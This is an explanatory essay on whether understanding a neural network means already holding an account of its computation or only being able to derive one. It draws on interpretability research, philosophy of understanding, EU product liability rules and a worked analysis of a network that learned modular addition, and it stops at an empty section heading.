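# Whether understanding a neural network means holding an account of its reasoning or being able to derive one

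## The question and the terms it needs

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a typed question, into an output through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. Developers choose the layout of the calculation and fill it with adjustable numbers. Instead of writing rules for the task, they run an automatic procedure that tunes those numbers on examples until the outputs are right often enough. The finished network can work well even though no one, including its developers, can explain how it gets from a given question to a given answer. Yet the developers can open a file and read every number in the network. Whether anyone understands the network then depends on whether understanding requires that someone already has an explanation of how it works, or only that someone could work one out.

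### Weights, activations and training

The adjustable numbers are the network's weights. They belong to small units, or neurons. A unit multiplies each number that reaches it by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a simple fixed function. One common function leaves positive sums alone and replaces negative ones with zero. For a whole layer of units the rule is

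*h* = σ(*Wx* + *b*)

where *x* is the list of incoming numbers, *W* the table of weights, *b* the list of biases and σ the fixed function. The numbers in *h* are the layer's activations, and the next layer takes them as its input. Activations differ with every input, while the weights stay put once training is over.

During training, a program feeds the network an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this a very large number of times. People therefore specify how models learn but not what they learn, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) put it in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the insides of networks. The same holds for large language models, the networks behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, writes in *Tracing the thoughts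 of a large language model* (2025) that the strategies such a model learns in training "arrive inscrutable" to its developers.

Having a record of a network's weights is different from having an account of the network, though in a small enough case the difference nearly vanishes. Suppose a single unit has two inputs, each either 0 or 1, two weights of 1, and a bias of −1. Those three numbers are the complete record. An account of the unit is the sentence "it gives 1 when both inputs are on, and otherwise 0". Someone who understands that sentence can tell at once what happens if one input drops out, and can work out with a little thought what would happen if the bias were raised to 0 (either input alone would then activate the unit). Anyone can work out this account from the three numbers, but nobody can do the same from billions of weights, even though they are just as complete a record.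 Millière and Buckner (2024) point out in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* that a whole language model could be written as a single mathematical function, but that the formula alone would be useless for explaining why the model behaves as it does in a particular context. Lillicrap and Kording (2019) had made a similar complaint in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* about image classifiers whose every weight they could inspect.

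An *account of a model's reasoning* is a statement of how the network gets from inputs to outputs that lets someone answer questions about what the network would do and why. "Reasoning" here means whatever computation lies between input and output, and does not imply that the network thinks. Anyone who has the weights can find out what the network would do on a changed input by running it, and for many purposes that is enough. But each run covers only one input, doesn't explain the output, and doesn't help with cases that nobody thought to try.

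### Interpretability and circuits

Interpretability research tries to supply such accounts by explaining what a trained network computes. Some of it only relates a network's inputs to its outputs, for example by finding which words of a question most affected the answer. Mechanistic interpretability works from the network's internal parts, and Barez and colleagues also require researchers to support causal claims by changing those parts and observing what happens. Finding information in the activations does not meet this requirement, since the network may never use that information. Researchers do this work because two models can give identical answers on every test through quite different computations, one robust and the other a shortcut that fails in new conditions. The work takes computing power, researchers' time and slow experiments, and it requires access to the activations, which outside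 users often lack.

Mechanistic researchers usually look for a circuit, a set of connected parts inside a network that together carry out one identifiable computation. A single unit often responds to several unrelated things, so many researchers instead treat features, patterns in the activations that correspond to one concept, as the parts. Anthropic found a circuit behind one kind of refusal in its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. By default, the circuit pushes the model to reply that it lacks the information to answer. When a question concerns someone familiar, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, a feature for known entities switches the default off. The unfamiliar name Michael Batkin leaves the default on, and the model declines to answer. The researchers checked this by activating the "known answer" features directly, and the model then consistently claimed that Batkin plays chess.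 If this account is right, the model should also be prone to inventing answers when a name is familiar but it has no other facts about the person, and the researchers did find such cases.

### Two developers

Suppose two companies, A and B, each offer a chat model to the public, and both models refuse some questions about medicines. They will explain what a sedative does but will not give certain doses. An engineer at company A has spent months studying these refusals. She knows which features make a refusal more or less likely, and she can use this to predict whether the model would refuse a nurse who mentions her ward, or the same question asked in Portuguese. Her colleagues can check her predictions by writing them down and then running the model.

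Nobody at developer B could do more than read out test results. B does have the weights, enough computing power, the right software, and three people who have traced refusals in earlier models. Based on that work, the three estimate that they could produce an account as good as A's in two weeks, but nobody has asked them to start.

If a hospital called this afternoon to ask how B's model will treat its nurses, B could not answer. Its staff don't know whether an investigation of the model's refusals would find a sensible rule about dangerous doses, a crude reaction to a list of drug names, or something else. One can still argue that B understands the refusals, because it could explain them after two weeks' work whenever it chose, and A's engineer also has to stop and think before some of her answers. But the two weeks are an estimate. A's colleagues can test her claim today. A good record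 on earlier models makes B's claim credible, but only doing the work would settle it.

A has *held understanding*, meaning that some person or group has the account now and can use it. B has *available understanding*, meaning that nobody has the account yet, but specific people with specified access and tools could derive it within a specified time. Whether B's position counts simply as "understanding" depends partly on whether understanding is an ability, as some philosophers hold, and if so, which ability it is.

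Neither term guarantees that the account is complete. Anthropic reports that, even on short prompts, its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation. Barez and colleagues warn that finding one direction in the activations that makes refusals more or less likely does not show that it is the only one. A's engineer may have traced one route to a refusal and missed another, in which case she understands only the route she traced.

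### Four grades

Held understanding covers two rather different situations, and "could derive it" covers a great many, so a finer scale is useful.

An account that someone is using now ranks highest. For example, A's team plans to tighten the model's refusals, but the engineer warns in the meeting that the change would also make the model refuse veterinary surgeons, so the team drops the plan.

A can also hold the same account without using it. A month later the engineer is busy on another project, and the team meets without her and lets the change through, although someone could have telephoned her to ask what she knew. The lower boundary of this grade is not sharp. If she resigns and leaves forty pages of notes, a colleague who has mastered them still holds the account. If nobody left at A can follow the notes, A is in B's position or a worse one, and the notes are raw material for an account,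 like the weights, though much more helpful.

The next case is an account that can be derived with stated resources, and this is B's position. Anthropic reported in March 2025 that its researchers needed a few hours to understand the circuits their tool displayed for a prompt of only tens of words. If "a few" means three, two people each working thirty hours a week could get through forty such prompts in two weeks. Forty traced prompts may not add up to an account of the refusals in general, and B's estimate has to allow for that too.

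The last grade is an account derivable only in principle: it exists, and someone could find it given unlimited time, skill and computing power. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) gives a precise example. Take a network, one input and a size limit, and ask for a set of units within the limit that, on its own, gives the same output as the full network. Without the limit, the whole network would qualify, which is no help to anyone. With the limit, the sure method is to try every set. A network of 100 units has 2<sup>100</sup> sets, about 10<sup>30</sup>, and a computer that checked a billion a second would need some forty trillion years. The paper proves that this question and many like it are NP-hard, which means that no known method avoids such rapid growth in the worst case. The difficulty remains even in shallow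 networks, and many of the questions are hard to answer even approximately.

These results cover worst cases in one simple type of network, and a particular trained network may be easier to analyze. Adolfi and colleagues also proved that some more modest questions can be answered efficiently, such as finding a circuit with one part known to be indispensable and others that may be superfluous. A single network can therefore fall into different grades for different questions.

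All four grades assume that an account exists. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes mechanistic interpretability as guided by the belief that networks admit a human-understandable description. "Belief" is a fair word, since nobody has proved this. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) distinguishes systems that people could understand in principle, but not in practice because they have too many weights, from systems that no human is in a position to understand at all. With the second kind, more time would not help anyone derive an account.

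### What "available" leaves out

"We could find out" is true of nearly any network if the conditions are loose enough. Part of the reason is that opacity, or how difficult it is to know and understand why a system's outcomes arise, depends on the observer as well as the system. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) summarises a 2016 analysis by Jenna Burrell, which traced opacity to scale and complexity, technical illiteracy, and corporate or state secrecy. Each can make B's claim false without any change to the weights.

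Secrecy limits access to the model. A hospital that rents B's model over the internet sees only questions and answers, so it cannot do what B's staff could do, however long it had. Skill depends on people. If the three specialists leave for a competitor, B keeps its files but can no longer do the work in two weeks. Scale affects the tools and time they need. Most current methods for finding circuits explain how a model produces one token (a word or piece of a word), and Barez and colleagues note that behaviour which unfolds over many tokens remains hard to trace. An estimate that B's team based on one-line refusals would be a poor guide if the new model writes pages of working before deciding whether to refuse. Whether two weeks is fast enough also depends on whether the launch is in the spring or on Friday.

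The statement that an account is "available" could mean that producing it would take two weeks of work or forty trillion years of computing. A more definite claim would be that three named people, with full access to the weights and the software they used last year, could explain within two weeks why the model refuses a specified set of forty questions. The word "could" still leaves the probability of success unstated, and a record of the team's earlier estimates would help to determine it.

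### Where the answer makes a difference

Before a release, B can often derive the account first, though this causes a delay. Reviewers still have to decide whether they want the account itself or will accept evidence that B could produce one. A developer might cite either in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Time matters more when overseeing a running system, because a person with minutes to decide whether to stop a model cannot wait two weeks for an explanation. An investigator working after an accident perhaps can.

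Liability law has provisions both on what a company has and on what someone could have found out. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026) explains that the European Union's new Product Liability Directive covers AI systems and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Under Article 9, a defendant facing a plausible claim must on request disclose relevant evidence "at the defendant's disposal". The notes of A's engineer would seem to qualify, while B has test logs but no such notes. Under Article 10, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely, the court presumes the defect, though the defendant may rebut the presumption. Article 11 exempts a manufacturer from liability if it proves that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the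 defect. On that wording, it would not help B that its three specialists never looked. The article doesn't specify the people, tools or period for the search, so courts will have to decide how much effort to assume when judging whether a defect "could be discovered".

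## What ability accounts say about an account nobody holds yet

Developer B could argue that understanding is an ability, and that people keep their abilities while they are not using them. A pianist on a train, for example, still has the ability to play the piano. B's three specialists are able to work out why its model refuses certain questions, even though they have not begun, so by this argument B already understands the refusals.

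Philosophers disagree about the first premise. Some think understanding is a state of mind that gives people abilities. If they are right, the argument fails, because nobody at B is in that state. If understanding is itself an ability, whether the argument works depends on which ability it is, and on how much time and work a person can need and still count as able.

### A state that someone has reached

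The usual word for this state is "grasping". The philosopher Jonathan Kvanvig holds that a person who understands a body of information grasps how its parts fit together, and he calls this grasp internal. Kareem Khalifa sets a more definite minimum, which *Towards Ideal Understanding* (Hubert and Malfatti, 2023) discusses. A person minimally understands why something happens if she believes that a particular explanation accounts for it and is at least approximately right. B's staff have no particular explanation in mind, so they have no such belief.

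Understanding also comes in degrees, and Hubert and Malfatti note that the threshold for saying that someone "understands" depends on who the person is and what she is trying to do. This helps B a little. Its staff know from tests that the model refuses certain doses, and from earlier models what tends to cause refusals. That might be enough for a school visit, but not for a hospital that wants to know how the model will respond to its nurses.

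*Why We Care About Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) gives a version of the state view in which understanding a domain means having a mental model of its connections and regularities. Competence is separate, and consists in what a person succeeds in doing. The paper also explains why people would want such a concept of understanding. Competence is hard to observe, because a track record takes a long time to assemble and mostly covers routine conditions. People therefore look for signs of a good mental model, and use them to decide whom to trust and whom to learn from. The hospital could sensibly trust B's specialists to investigate, but nobody could learn from them why this model refuses, because they have not worked that out yet.

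Henk de Regt, a philosopher of science, holds that scientists understand a phenomenon if "there is an explanation" of it that fits the evidence, is consistent, and rests on an intelligible theory. A theory is intelligible to scientists who can see roughly what follows from it without exact calculation. Taken literally, "there is" does not require anyone to have the explanation, so a phenomenon could count as understood before anybody had thought about it. Delarivière and Van Kerkhove (2021), in *The mark of understanding*, reject a related reading, on which understanding is simply having an explanation, because de Regt also says that understanding a theory takes skill in using it. His view therefore belongs partly with the ability accounts.

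The same ambiguity appears in a dispute about whether neural networks are explainable at all. Adrian Erasmus and two colleagues argue that an explanation remains an explanation however complicated it becomes. A full list of a network's weights and connections, together with the input, would then explain an output even if nobody could follow it. Páez, in *Axe the X in XAI*, replies that their claim is trivial if "explanation" means the causes themselves, known or unknown, and false if it means that someone can always state those causes truly. He grants that a true description of the network exists but thinks humans can never reach it. He says that nobody can check the values in the hidden layers, which is a weak reason where developers are concerned, since B has those values in a file. His better reason is that even a person who sees every weight may be unable to relate the weights to the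 features of the input, because the effect of changing one input depends on all the others. Páez prefers to define understanding a system by a person's success in using it.

### Hills's six abilities and one refusal

Ability accounts of understanding often begin with the objection that nobody can inspect mental states. Delarivière and Van Kerkhove argue that we credit Euclid with understanding geometry because of what he could do, though we know nothing of what went on in his head. If an extremely competent person turned out to have unusual mental states, we would widen our idea of the right state and still say that she understands. On their view, a person understands something if she has enough of the abilities appropriate to it in the context. They give no fixed list of abilities, because geometry and car repair require different ones.

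Alison Hills lists the abilities involved in understanding *why* something is so, where *p* is the fact and *q* is the reason for it. Suppose A's model refused to tell a nurse the highest safe dose of a sedative (*p*). According to A's engineer, the request for a number of milligrams activated a feature for dosing, and nothing in the question activated the features that suppress refusals (*q*). Hills's list also covers similar facts with similar reasons, such as the model's response to a veterinary surgeon. The table compares the engineer with B's specialists, whose own model gave the same refusal.

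| Hills's ability | What it would take here | A's engineer | B's specialists today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow someone else's explanation of *p* | Follow a colleague's description of the features behind the refusal | Yes | Yes, if anyone had one to give |
| Explain *p* in her own words | Tell the hospital why the model refused the nurse | Yes | No |
| Conclude *p* from *q* | Hear which features were active, and conclude that the model refused | Yes | Probably |
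| Conclude a similar fact from a similar reason | Hear how the surgeon's question changed the activations, and say whether the model refused | Yes | Perhaps |
| Given *p*, supply *q* | Hear of the refusal, and name the features responsible | Yes | No |
| Given a similar fact, supply its reason | Hear that the model refused the surgeon too, and say why | Yes | No |

B's specialists already have some of these abilities, or something close to them. Their experience with earlier models lets them follow an explanation someone else supplies and draw conclusions from it. They lack the abilities that require them to supply the explanation themselves. Hills adds that a person who understands must treat *q* as the reason for *p*, not just believe that it is, and she compares this to having the relation between the two under one's control. She leaves open whether understanding consists of these abilities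 or is only their basis, but she favours the first view.

The list doesn't refute B, however, because it sets no time limit. B's specialists "can" name the features responsible for a refusal if they have two weeks to do it.

### Six clusters for AI systems

Researchers in explainable AI, which tries to make AI systems understandable to the people who use them or are affected by their decisions, have sorted the relevant abilities into six clusters. Their running example is a program that ranks job applicants.

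A hiring manager *recognises* what an output means when she sees that the program has put an applicant called April in tenth place. *Assessing* means being able to tell when a ranking is unreasonable or unfair. A careers consultant who has seen the program at work may be able to *predict* that it will rank April highly. April *intervenes* if she rewrites her application in a way she knows will raise her rank, and a developer intervenes by changing how the program weighs applications. *Explaining* means giving the causes of a ranking or describing how the program's parts produce it. *Designing* is the most demanding ability. It means specifying the parts and how they are arranged so that the whole does what its makers require. Training a neural network does not count as designing it, since nobody specifies what the parts will do.

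The researchers treat this order as a rough guide to difficulty and put intervening and explaining on the same level. A person may have a harder ability without an easier one. For example, a programmer may be able to explain exactly how the program reached its ranking but know too little about the job to tell whether the ranking is sensible.

A and B can both recognise a refusal and assess whether it was reasonable to refuse a nurse. B can predict its model's behaviour fairly well on questions that resemble the ones in its tests. B's ability to intervene is more doubtful. It could retrain the model on examples of nurses getting answers, and refusals would probably become rarer, but nobody at B could predict what else would change. Only A can explain its model's refusals. Neither company could design such a model in the demanding sense.

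So B understands its model in several respects, and its claim to available understanding concerns the rest. This makes the dispute smaller and easier to settle, because one can ask which ability a given purpose requires. April needs to assess whether the program rejected her unfairly. An auditor who vouches for the program also has to predict that it will keep treating applicants fairly, and a developer who wants to repair an unfair program has to intervene. But neither the clusters nor Hills's account includes a time limit. If B says that it *can* explain the refusals, one still has to decide whether that claim allows for two weeks of research before B gives the explanation.

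### Abilities that nobody is using

An ability concerns what could happen as well as what does happen. A meteorologist who never makes a forecast may still be able to make one. Delarivière and Van Kerkhove adopt John Greco's formulation, in which someone has an ability if she would succeed in a range of situations similar to her usual ones. A lucky guesser doesn't meet this condition, because small changes in the question would make her fail. Someone with tape over her mouth still has the ability to answer, because the tape only masks it and she would answer as soon as the tape was removed.

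B might compare its specialists' busy schedule to the tape. But if B cancelled all their other work this afternoon, they still could not tell the hospital why the model refuses, because they would only be starting to find out.

B could also argue that it is very close to success. If a manager had given the order two weeks ago, the account would be ready now, and that world is surely similar to ours. But in that world the specialists have learned something they have not learned here. Greco's test makes sense if it varies a person's situation but keeps her knowledge fixed. If it could also add whatever she might have learned, every able student would already understand next year's course.

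Delarivière and Van Kerkhove's view is in some ways the most favorable to B. They do not require a person to have stored the relevant facts, so long as she keeps responding appropriately. They also see only a difference of degree between a disposition, such as the fragility of glass, and a power that somebody uses at will. If B responded well to the hospital's questions, they would not ask what lay behind the answers, but B cannot respond.

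### Aristotle and Kenny on being able to learn

Aristotle described B's position in *De Anima* II.5 (his treatise on the soul), using grammar as his example. Someone who has never studied grammar can be called a knower in the weak sense that human beings can learn. Someone who has learned it is a knower in a stronger sense, since he can use his knowledge whenever he wants, if nothing prevents him. Someone looking at a letter and recognising it as an A is using that knowledge at that moment.

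Both the untaught person and the grammarian who is thinking about something else are only potentially using grammar. The untaught person has to change by learning before he can use it, while the grammarian just has to turn his attention to a letter, and Aristotle doubts whether that is an alteration at all. When A's engineer is working on another project, she is like the grammarian. B's specialists are like the untaught person. They are much better prepared than a child on the first day of school, but the child has a teacher who knows grammar, and nobody can teach the specialists what they need to find out.

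The British philosopher Anthony Kenny separated abilities from capacities to acquire them, and described the human mind as a capacity to acquire intellectual abilities such as the mastery of a language. A baby who speaks neither Welsh nor Japanese has the capacity to learn both. Kenny also distinguished an ability from the opportunity to use it, and from its *vehicle*, which is what gives a thing its power (alcohol is the vehicle of whisky's power to intoxicate). B's weights and tracing software might be compared to part of a vehicle for understanding, but owning them is different from having the ability. The hospital that rents the model doesn't even have the opportunity to use such an ability.

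These distinctions show where B's argument goes wrong. The specialists keep their ability to investigate refusals while they are on the train and not using it, just as the pianist keeps her ability to play. But B's conclusion is about a different ability, answering questions about this model's refusals, which the specialists so far have only the capacity to acquire. B would need the further premise that anyone who can acquire an ability already has it, and the baby is a counterexample to that premise.

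Defining abilities as dispositions doesn't help, because the definition needs a time limit and fixed conditions, just as the word "available" does. Some philosophers say that a person can do something if she would do it if she tried. Without limits, that definition covers both B's specialists, who would explain the refusals if they tried for two weeks, and an English speaker with no Welsh, who would speak it if she tried for three years. Ordinary dispositions come with such limits. Glass is fragile because it breaks when struck, whereas almost anything will break after enough time in a furnace.

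Rancourt's *Understanding and Its Role in Inquiry* (2016) comes closer to what B needs because it treats understanding as the ability to extract relevant information and exploit it. B's specialists can extract information from a network, but they have not yet extracted what they would need to answer the hospital, so for now they have nothing to exploit.

### Stuart's requirement of skill

In *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding*, Stuart argues that merely having an ability is not enough for understanding. People with perfect eyesight can see more than people with slightly worse eyesight, but they don't understand anything better as a result. Having more detail within reach is not enough either, so someone standing in an archive does not understand history just because she is surrounded by documents. A radiologist's ability to spot a tumour in an X-ray does count as understanding, because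 she learned to do it and directs her own scanning and judging.

Stuart therefore requires skills, which are task-specific abilities that a person learns by practice and uses intentionally. His definition applies to practical understanding, the kind that shows in what people can do with a thing. A person has practical understanding of a system if she has the skills to manipulate it or its parts reliably for her goals, and if she is responsible for having those skills and so deserves credit for them. Stuart thinks that explaining a phenomenon or grasping a whole subject often requires practical understanding too.

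B has an excellent archive in its complete weights and test logs, and it employs three people with skills they worked to acquire. Stuart prefers to describe skills at a middling level of generality, such as playing the guitar rather than playing one particular guitar. A guitarist can play an unfamiliar guitar straight away, but B's specialists need a fortnight before they can explain a single refusal by its new model. The comparison therefore gives B little support for saying that their skill with language models covers the new one. They can begin a competent investigation straight away because they understand how to use the tracing tools. That understanding is useful, but it doesn't yet answer the hospital's question about the refusals.

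The demand for responsibility is less persuasive. Suppose two engineers predict refusals equally well in every test, one after years of study and the other through a fluke of talent. The hospital would have no reason to prefer the first. Stuart allows for a lesser kind of understanding that earns no praise, such as an adult's understanding of a new road sign. In B's case, it matters much more that nobody has learned how the model refuses than that nobody deserves credit for it.

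### The mathematician who rebuilds a proof

The best reply on B's behalf is an analogy with mathematics. A logician probably could not recite a proof she taught last year, but she could reconstruct it with paper and perhaps an hour. Everyone would still say that she has understood it all along. If being able to produce the proof is enough for her to understand it, B may ask why being able to produce an account is not enough for its specialists.

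Wilkenfeld, in *Understanding as Compression*, builds a theory on such cases. He observes that just before an exam, his students may be able to recite more facts about logic than he can, including a derivation of 20 or 30 steps. He has never memorised the derivation because he can recreate it from some basic facts and rules he remembers. When he was a student himself, a classmate memorised an entire proof that a system of logic is sound (that it never leads from truths to a falsehood). If the classmate had forgotten even a trivial step in the middle, he would have been stuck, whereas an experienced logician would have filled the gap.

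Understanding, on this theory, is having a compact core together with a way of generating the rest. One person understands a thing better than another if she can generate more useful information about it from an accurate and shorter representation. To measure how short a representation is, Wilkenfeld borrows a principle from information theory called minimum description length. Among the possible hypotheses *H* about some data *D*, it selects the one that minimises

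*L*(*H*) + *L*(*D* | *H*)

where *L*(*H*) is the length of the hypothesis and *L*(*D* | *H*) is the length of what one must add to recover the data from it. A string of a million digits that alternates between 0 and 1 takes a million digits to write out. The instruction "alternate, start with 0, stop after a million" takes one line.

The same kind of compression works for refusals. Suppose B has a log of 10,000 test questions with the model's response to each. A's engineer could replace a log like that with a rule of a few lines about doses and a list of sixty exceptions. From these she could recover the whole log and predict the model's response to a question that is not in it.

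The weights are a problem for Wilkenfeld's theory because they too are a compact representation, far shorter than a table of the model's answers to every possible question, and a computer can generate any of those answers from them. If compression were all that mattered, anyone with a copy of the weights would understand the model extremely well. Wilkenfeld can answer that his theory is about persons and counts only compression that a person could use to reconstruct the information. Queloz and Beckmann go further and deny that understanding is compression. A stenographer who rewrote the astronomer Tycho Brahe's planetary records in shorthand would have compressed them without understanding the planets any better, whereas Kepler's three laws compressed them and did advance understanding. Queloz and Beckmann hold that a good mental model makes compression possible, and that people favour very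 compact models partly because they have to demonstrate their understanding to others and teach it.

For the refusals, B's specialists have only the weights and a method, and no such core. This suggests how they differ from the logician, but there are simpler ways to distinguish them.

### Speed, effort and discovery

Speed is a poor guide to who understands what, even if the logician is quicker and the hospital wants its answer this afternoon. A's engineer might need three days to work through her forty pages of notes and settle a difficult question, but the answer would still come from an account she holds. Suppose a company C buys a program that prints a correct explanation of any single refusal within two seconds. C's staff could answer many questions faster than the engineer. But before running the program they could not say why the model refuses anything, and in a meeting about a planned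 change to the model none of them would think of the veterinary surgeons. Some philosophers would count the staff and the program together as one thing that understands. Whether or not they are right, the program's speed does not enable the staff themselves to foresee a refusal.

The effort needed to get an account also doesn't show whether someone already understands. A tourist who has never seen a certain road sign could learn its meaning from a passer-by without effort, but he doesn't understand it until he asks. The logician, by contrast, may have to work hard for her hour.

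A more promising distinction is between rebuilding something and discovering it. The logician needs nothing from outside except paper. If A's computers failed for a day, the engineer could still answer questions about refusals, though she could not check her answers. B's specialists could only repeat the test results, because they would have to experiment on the network to find out what they need to know.

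Ability accounts need to distinguish rebuilding an account from discovering one. A person rebuilds an account if she knows its outline and how to fill it in, and discovers it if she still has to find the outline. Someone who knows the axioms of arithmetic has, in a sense, all the information she needs to prove many theorems, including some that nobody has thought of yet, but she does not already understand those proofs. Similarly, a person who had memorized B's weights perfectly would need no more data, but she would still have to work out the whole account. The logician also has a plan. She knows that the proof goes step by step through derivations of increasing length, and she knows what she has to show at each step. B's specialists don't yet know what sort of rule they are looking for, so they would be discovering an account.

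On this test, the logician understands the proof, A's engineer understands her model's refusals, and B's specialists do not yet understand theirs. Some cases fall in between. Suppose A retrains its model slightly. The engineer expects the same features to produce the refusals and sets aside an afternoon to confirm it. If she is right, she will have rebuilt most of her old account. If the refusals now depend on other features, she will have to discover a new account, and she may not realise this until the afternoon is over.

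### Overrating what one understands

Her confidence would not settle the matter, because people are often wrong about how much they understand. In experiments that the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil published in 2002, participants rated from 1 to 7 how well they understood how devices such as a zip, a flush toilet and a cylinder lock work. They then wrote the fullest step-by-step explanation they could, rated themselves again, answered a question that required knowledge of the mechanism, and read an expert's description. Their ratings typically fell once they had tried to explain the device. Rozenblit and Keil called this the *illusion of explanatory depth*. The effect was weaker for facts such as the names of capital cities, and they did not find it for procedures such as recipes or for the plots of films, so general overconfidence would not account for it.

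Part of their explanation is that people can work out a good deal about a device in front of them by looking at its parts, and they mistake what they could find out this way for an account they already hold. In keeping with this, participants overrated their understanding most on devices that had many visible parts relative to hidden ones.

An engineer with a model's weights and a tracing tool could easily make the same mistake. The participants were mostly university students thinking about household objects, so these results don't show how often specialists make it. But a company that says it holds an account has good reason to check, and checking takes little work compared with the research. The researchers behind the six clusters warn against relying on people's own reports of their understanding. They suggest asking people to reword an explanation, which exposes rote repetition, and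 to make predictions about changed cases, which exposes lucky guesses.

The engineer's colleagues at A can already test her predictions, and they could make the test stricter with little extra work. She would first write out her explanation of the refusals without using the tool. Someone else would choose the questions, since she would probably pick the kinds of cases she has already studied.

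## A small network whose algorithm was written out

Colleagues can test an engineer's explanation of a network only if she has one. In 2019, Lillicrap and Kording knew of nobody who had one for an ordinary image classifier. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and Lillicrap and Kording understood that code well enough to teach it to students. But the trained network has millions of weights, and they could not say how it distinguished cats from dogs.

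Lillicrap and Kording thought that understanding requires a compact description. Three rules are enough to make a player unbeatable at noughts and crosses, so anyone can learn them. Nobody has found a short list of rules for playing Go well, and any short list leaves out a great deal that matters. They expected image classifiers to resemble Go, because the world is full of details that don't follow from one another. Balloons, in their example, are made of rubber or foil, children and clowns often hold them, and a famous song has red ones. But they wrote that someone might yet find a compact description of such a network, or prove that people cannot understand it.

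### An argument that an explanation exists

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, are more hopeful. A network that does well on unseen examples must have learned some regularity in its training data, and any regularity makes a shorter description possible. They conclude that such a network contains an explanation of its own outputs, in the form of the structure it has learned.

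People might not be able to understand this explanation. To conclude that they could, Ayonrinde and Jaburi need a further claim, which they call explanatory optimism. The strong version is that humans, given enough time and good aids, can understand everything that matters to the behaviour of such a system. The weak version is that they can understand most of it. The claim would be false if networks relied heavily on what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call alien concepts, which nobody could translate into human terms. They present explanatory optimism as a conjecture and argue only that it is important, not that it is true. They say mechanistic interpretability cannot succeed if even the weak version is false.

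Even if somebody proved this, we still wouldn't have an explanation of any particular network, because it is possible to prove that something exists without finding it. In the board game Hex, for example, two players take turns placing stones, and each tries to connect her own two sides of the board. A draw is impossible, so one player must have a winning strategy. If the second player had one, the first could place a stone anywhere and then copy that strategy, since an extra stone never hurts. Both players would then be sure to win, which is impossible. The first player therefore has a winning strategy on a board of any size, but the proof doesn't reveal any of its moves, so understanding the proof doesn't make anyone better at the game.

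A proof of explanatory optimism would leave developer B in the same position, sure that an account of the refusals exists but unable to say what it is. Its specialists also could not count on a standard procedure for finding it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves think no general algorithm could find the best explanation for every network and every purpose.

### Addition on a circle

Researchers found the explanation for one small network and wrote it down. The network did addition modulo 113, which means adding two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and subtracting 113 if the total is 113 or more. For example, 70 + 60 gives 17. Clocks work the same way with 12, so three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock.

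In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. The network had one layer with 512 neurons and, judging by its stated dimensions, about 227,000 weights. It soon memorised the training sums but failed on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen sums rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed success *grokking*.

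At that point anyone could confirm that the network adds by running it on every possible input, but how it adds was still unknown. The first clue came from the embedding, the list of 128 numbers that the network assigns to each input number. The researchers applied a Fourier transform, which rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves, and found that only six frequencies contributed substantially. The later parts of the network used five of them, numbered 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

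Each frequency places the numbers from 0 to 112 around a circle. For frequency *k*, adding 1 turns the circle by the angle *w* = 360° × *k*/113. The network represents an input *a* by cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*), which are the coordinates of its point on the circle, and does the same for *b*. It then has to add the two angles, and a rule from school trigonometry does this:

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

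A similar rule gives the sine. Sine and cosine repeat after every full turn, so the network needs no separate step to subtract 113. The last step gives every possible answer *c* a score, cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is the right answer.

In the case of 70 + 60 at frequency 14, 70 lies at about 242.1° on the circle and 60 at about 156.1°. Their cosines are −0.468 and −0.914, and their sines are −0.884 and 0.405. The rule gives 0.428 + 0.358 = 0.786, which is the cosine of 38.2°, the angle of 17 on the same circle.

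One circle is not enough, though, because 25 lies only 3.2° from 17 and scores almost as well. The network therefore adds the scores from all five frequencies. If all five frequencies count equally, the two candidates compare as follows.

| Frequency | Score for 17 | Score for 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.998 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.990 |
| 41 | 1 | 0.819 |
| 42 | 1 | 0.986 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.418 |
| Total | 5 | 1.395 |

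### Testing the account by deleting parts

Nanda and colleagues tested this explanation with ablations, experiments that delete or replace part of a network and measure the effect. When they deleted any one of the five frequencies from the output scores, the network's error rose sharply. When they kept the five and deleted everything else, the error fell by 70%, so what they had removed was mostly noise. They also replaced 433 of the 512 neurons with short formulas in the sines and cosines of a single frequency. The error rose by only 3%, and accuracy did not change.

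These are good tests because the account could have failed them. Someone who knew only that the network adds correctly wouldn't know which deletions would ruin its performance.

The account also let the researchers see that the correct method had been forming for thousands of passes before a late, seemingly sudden jump in accuracy made it noticeable in the outputs. Since they knew which frequencies the finished network used, they could measure how far it had depended on them earlier in training. From roughly the 1,400th to the 9,400th pass, it came to depend on them more and more, while its results on unseen sums hardly changed. The jump came afterwards, as training removed the memorised answers that had been interfering.

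This success gives explanatory optimism only a little support. Addition modulo 113 is more like noughts and crosses than Go, because mathematicians had short descriptions of it long before anyone trained a network to do it. Lillicrap and Kording's doubts concerned tasks for which nobody has such a description. Nanda and colleagues say that even here the analysis took a lot of manual effort, and giving an account of a large language model takes far more.

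### A second algorithm for the same sums

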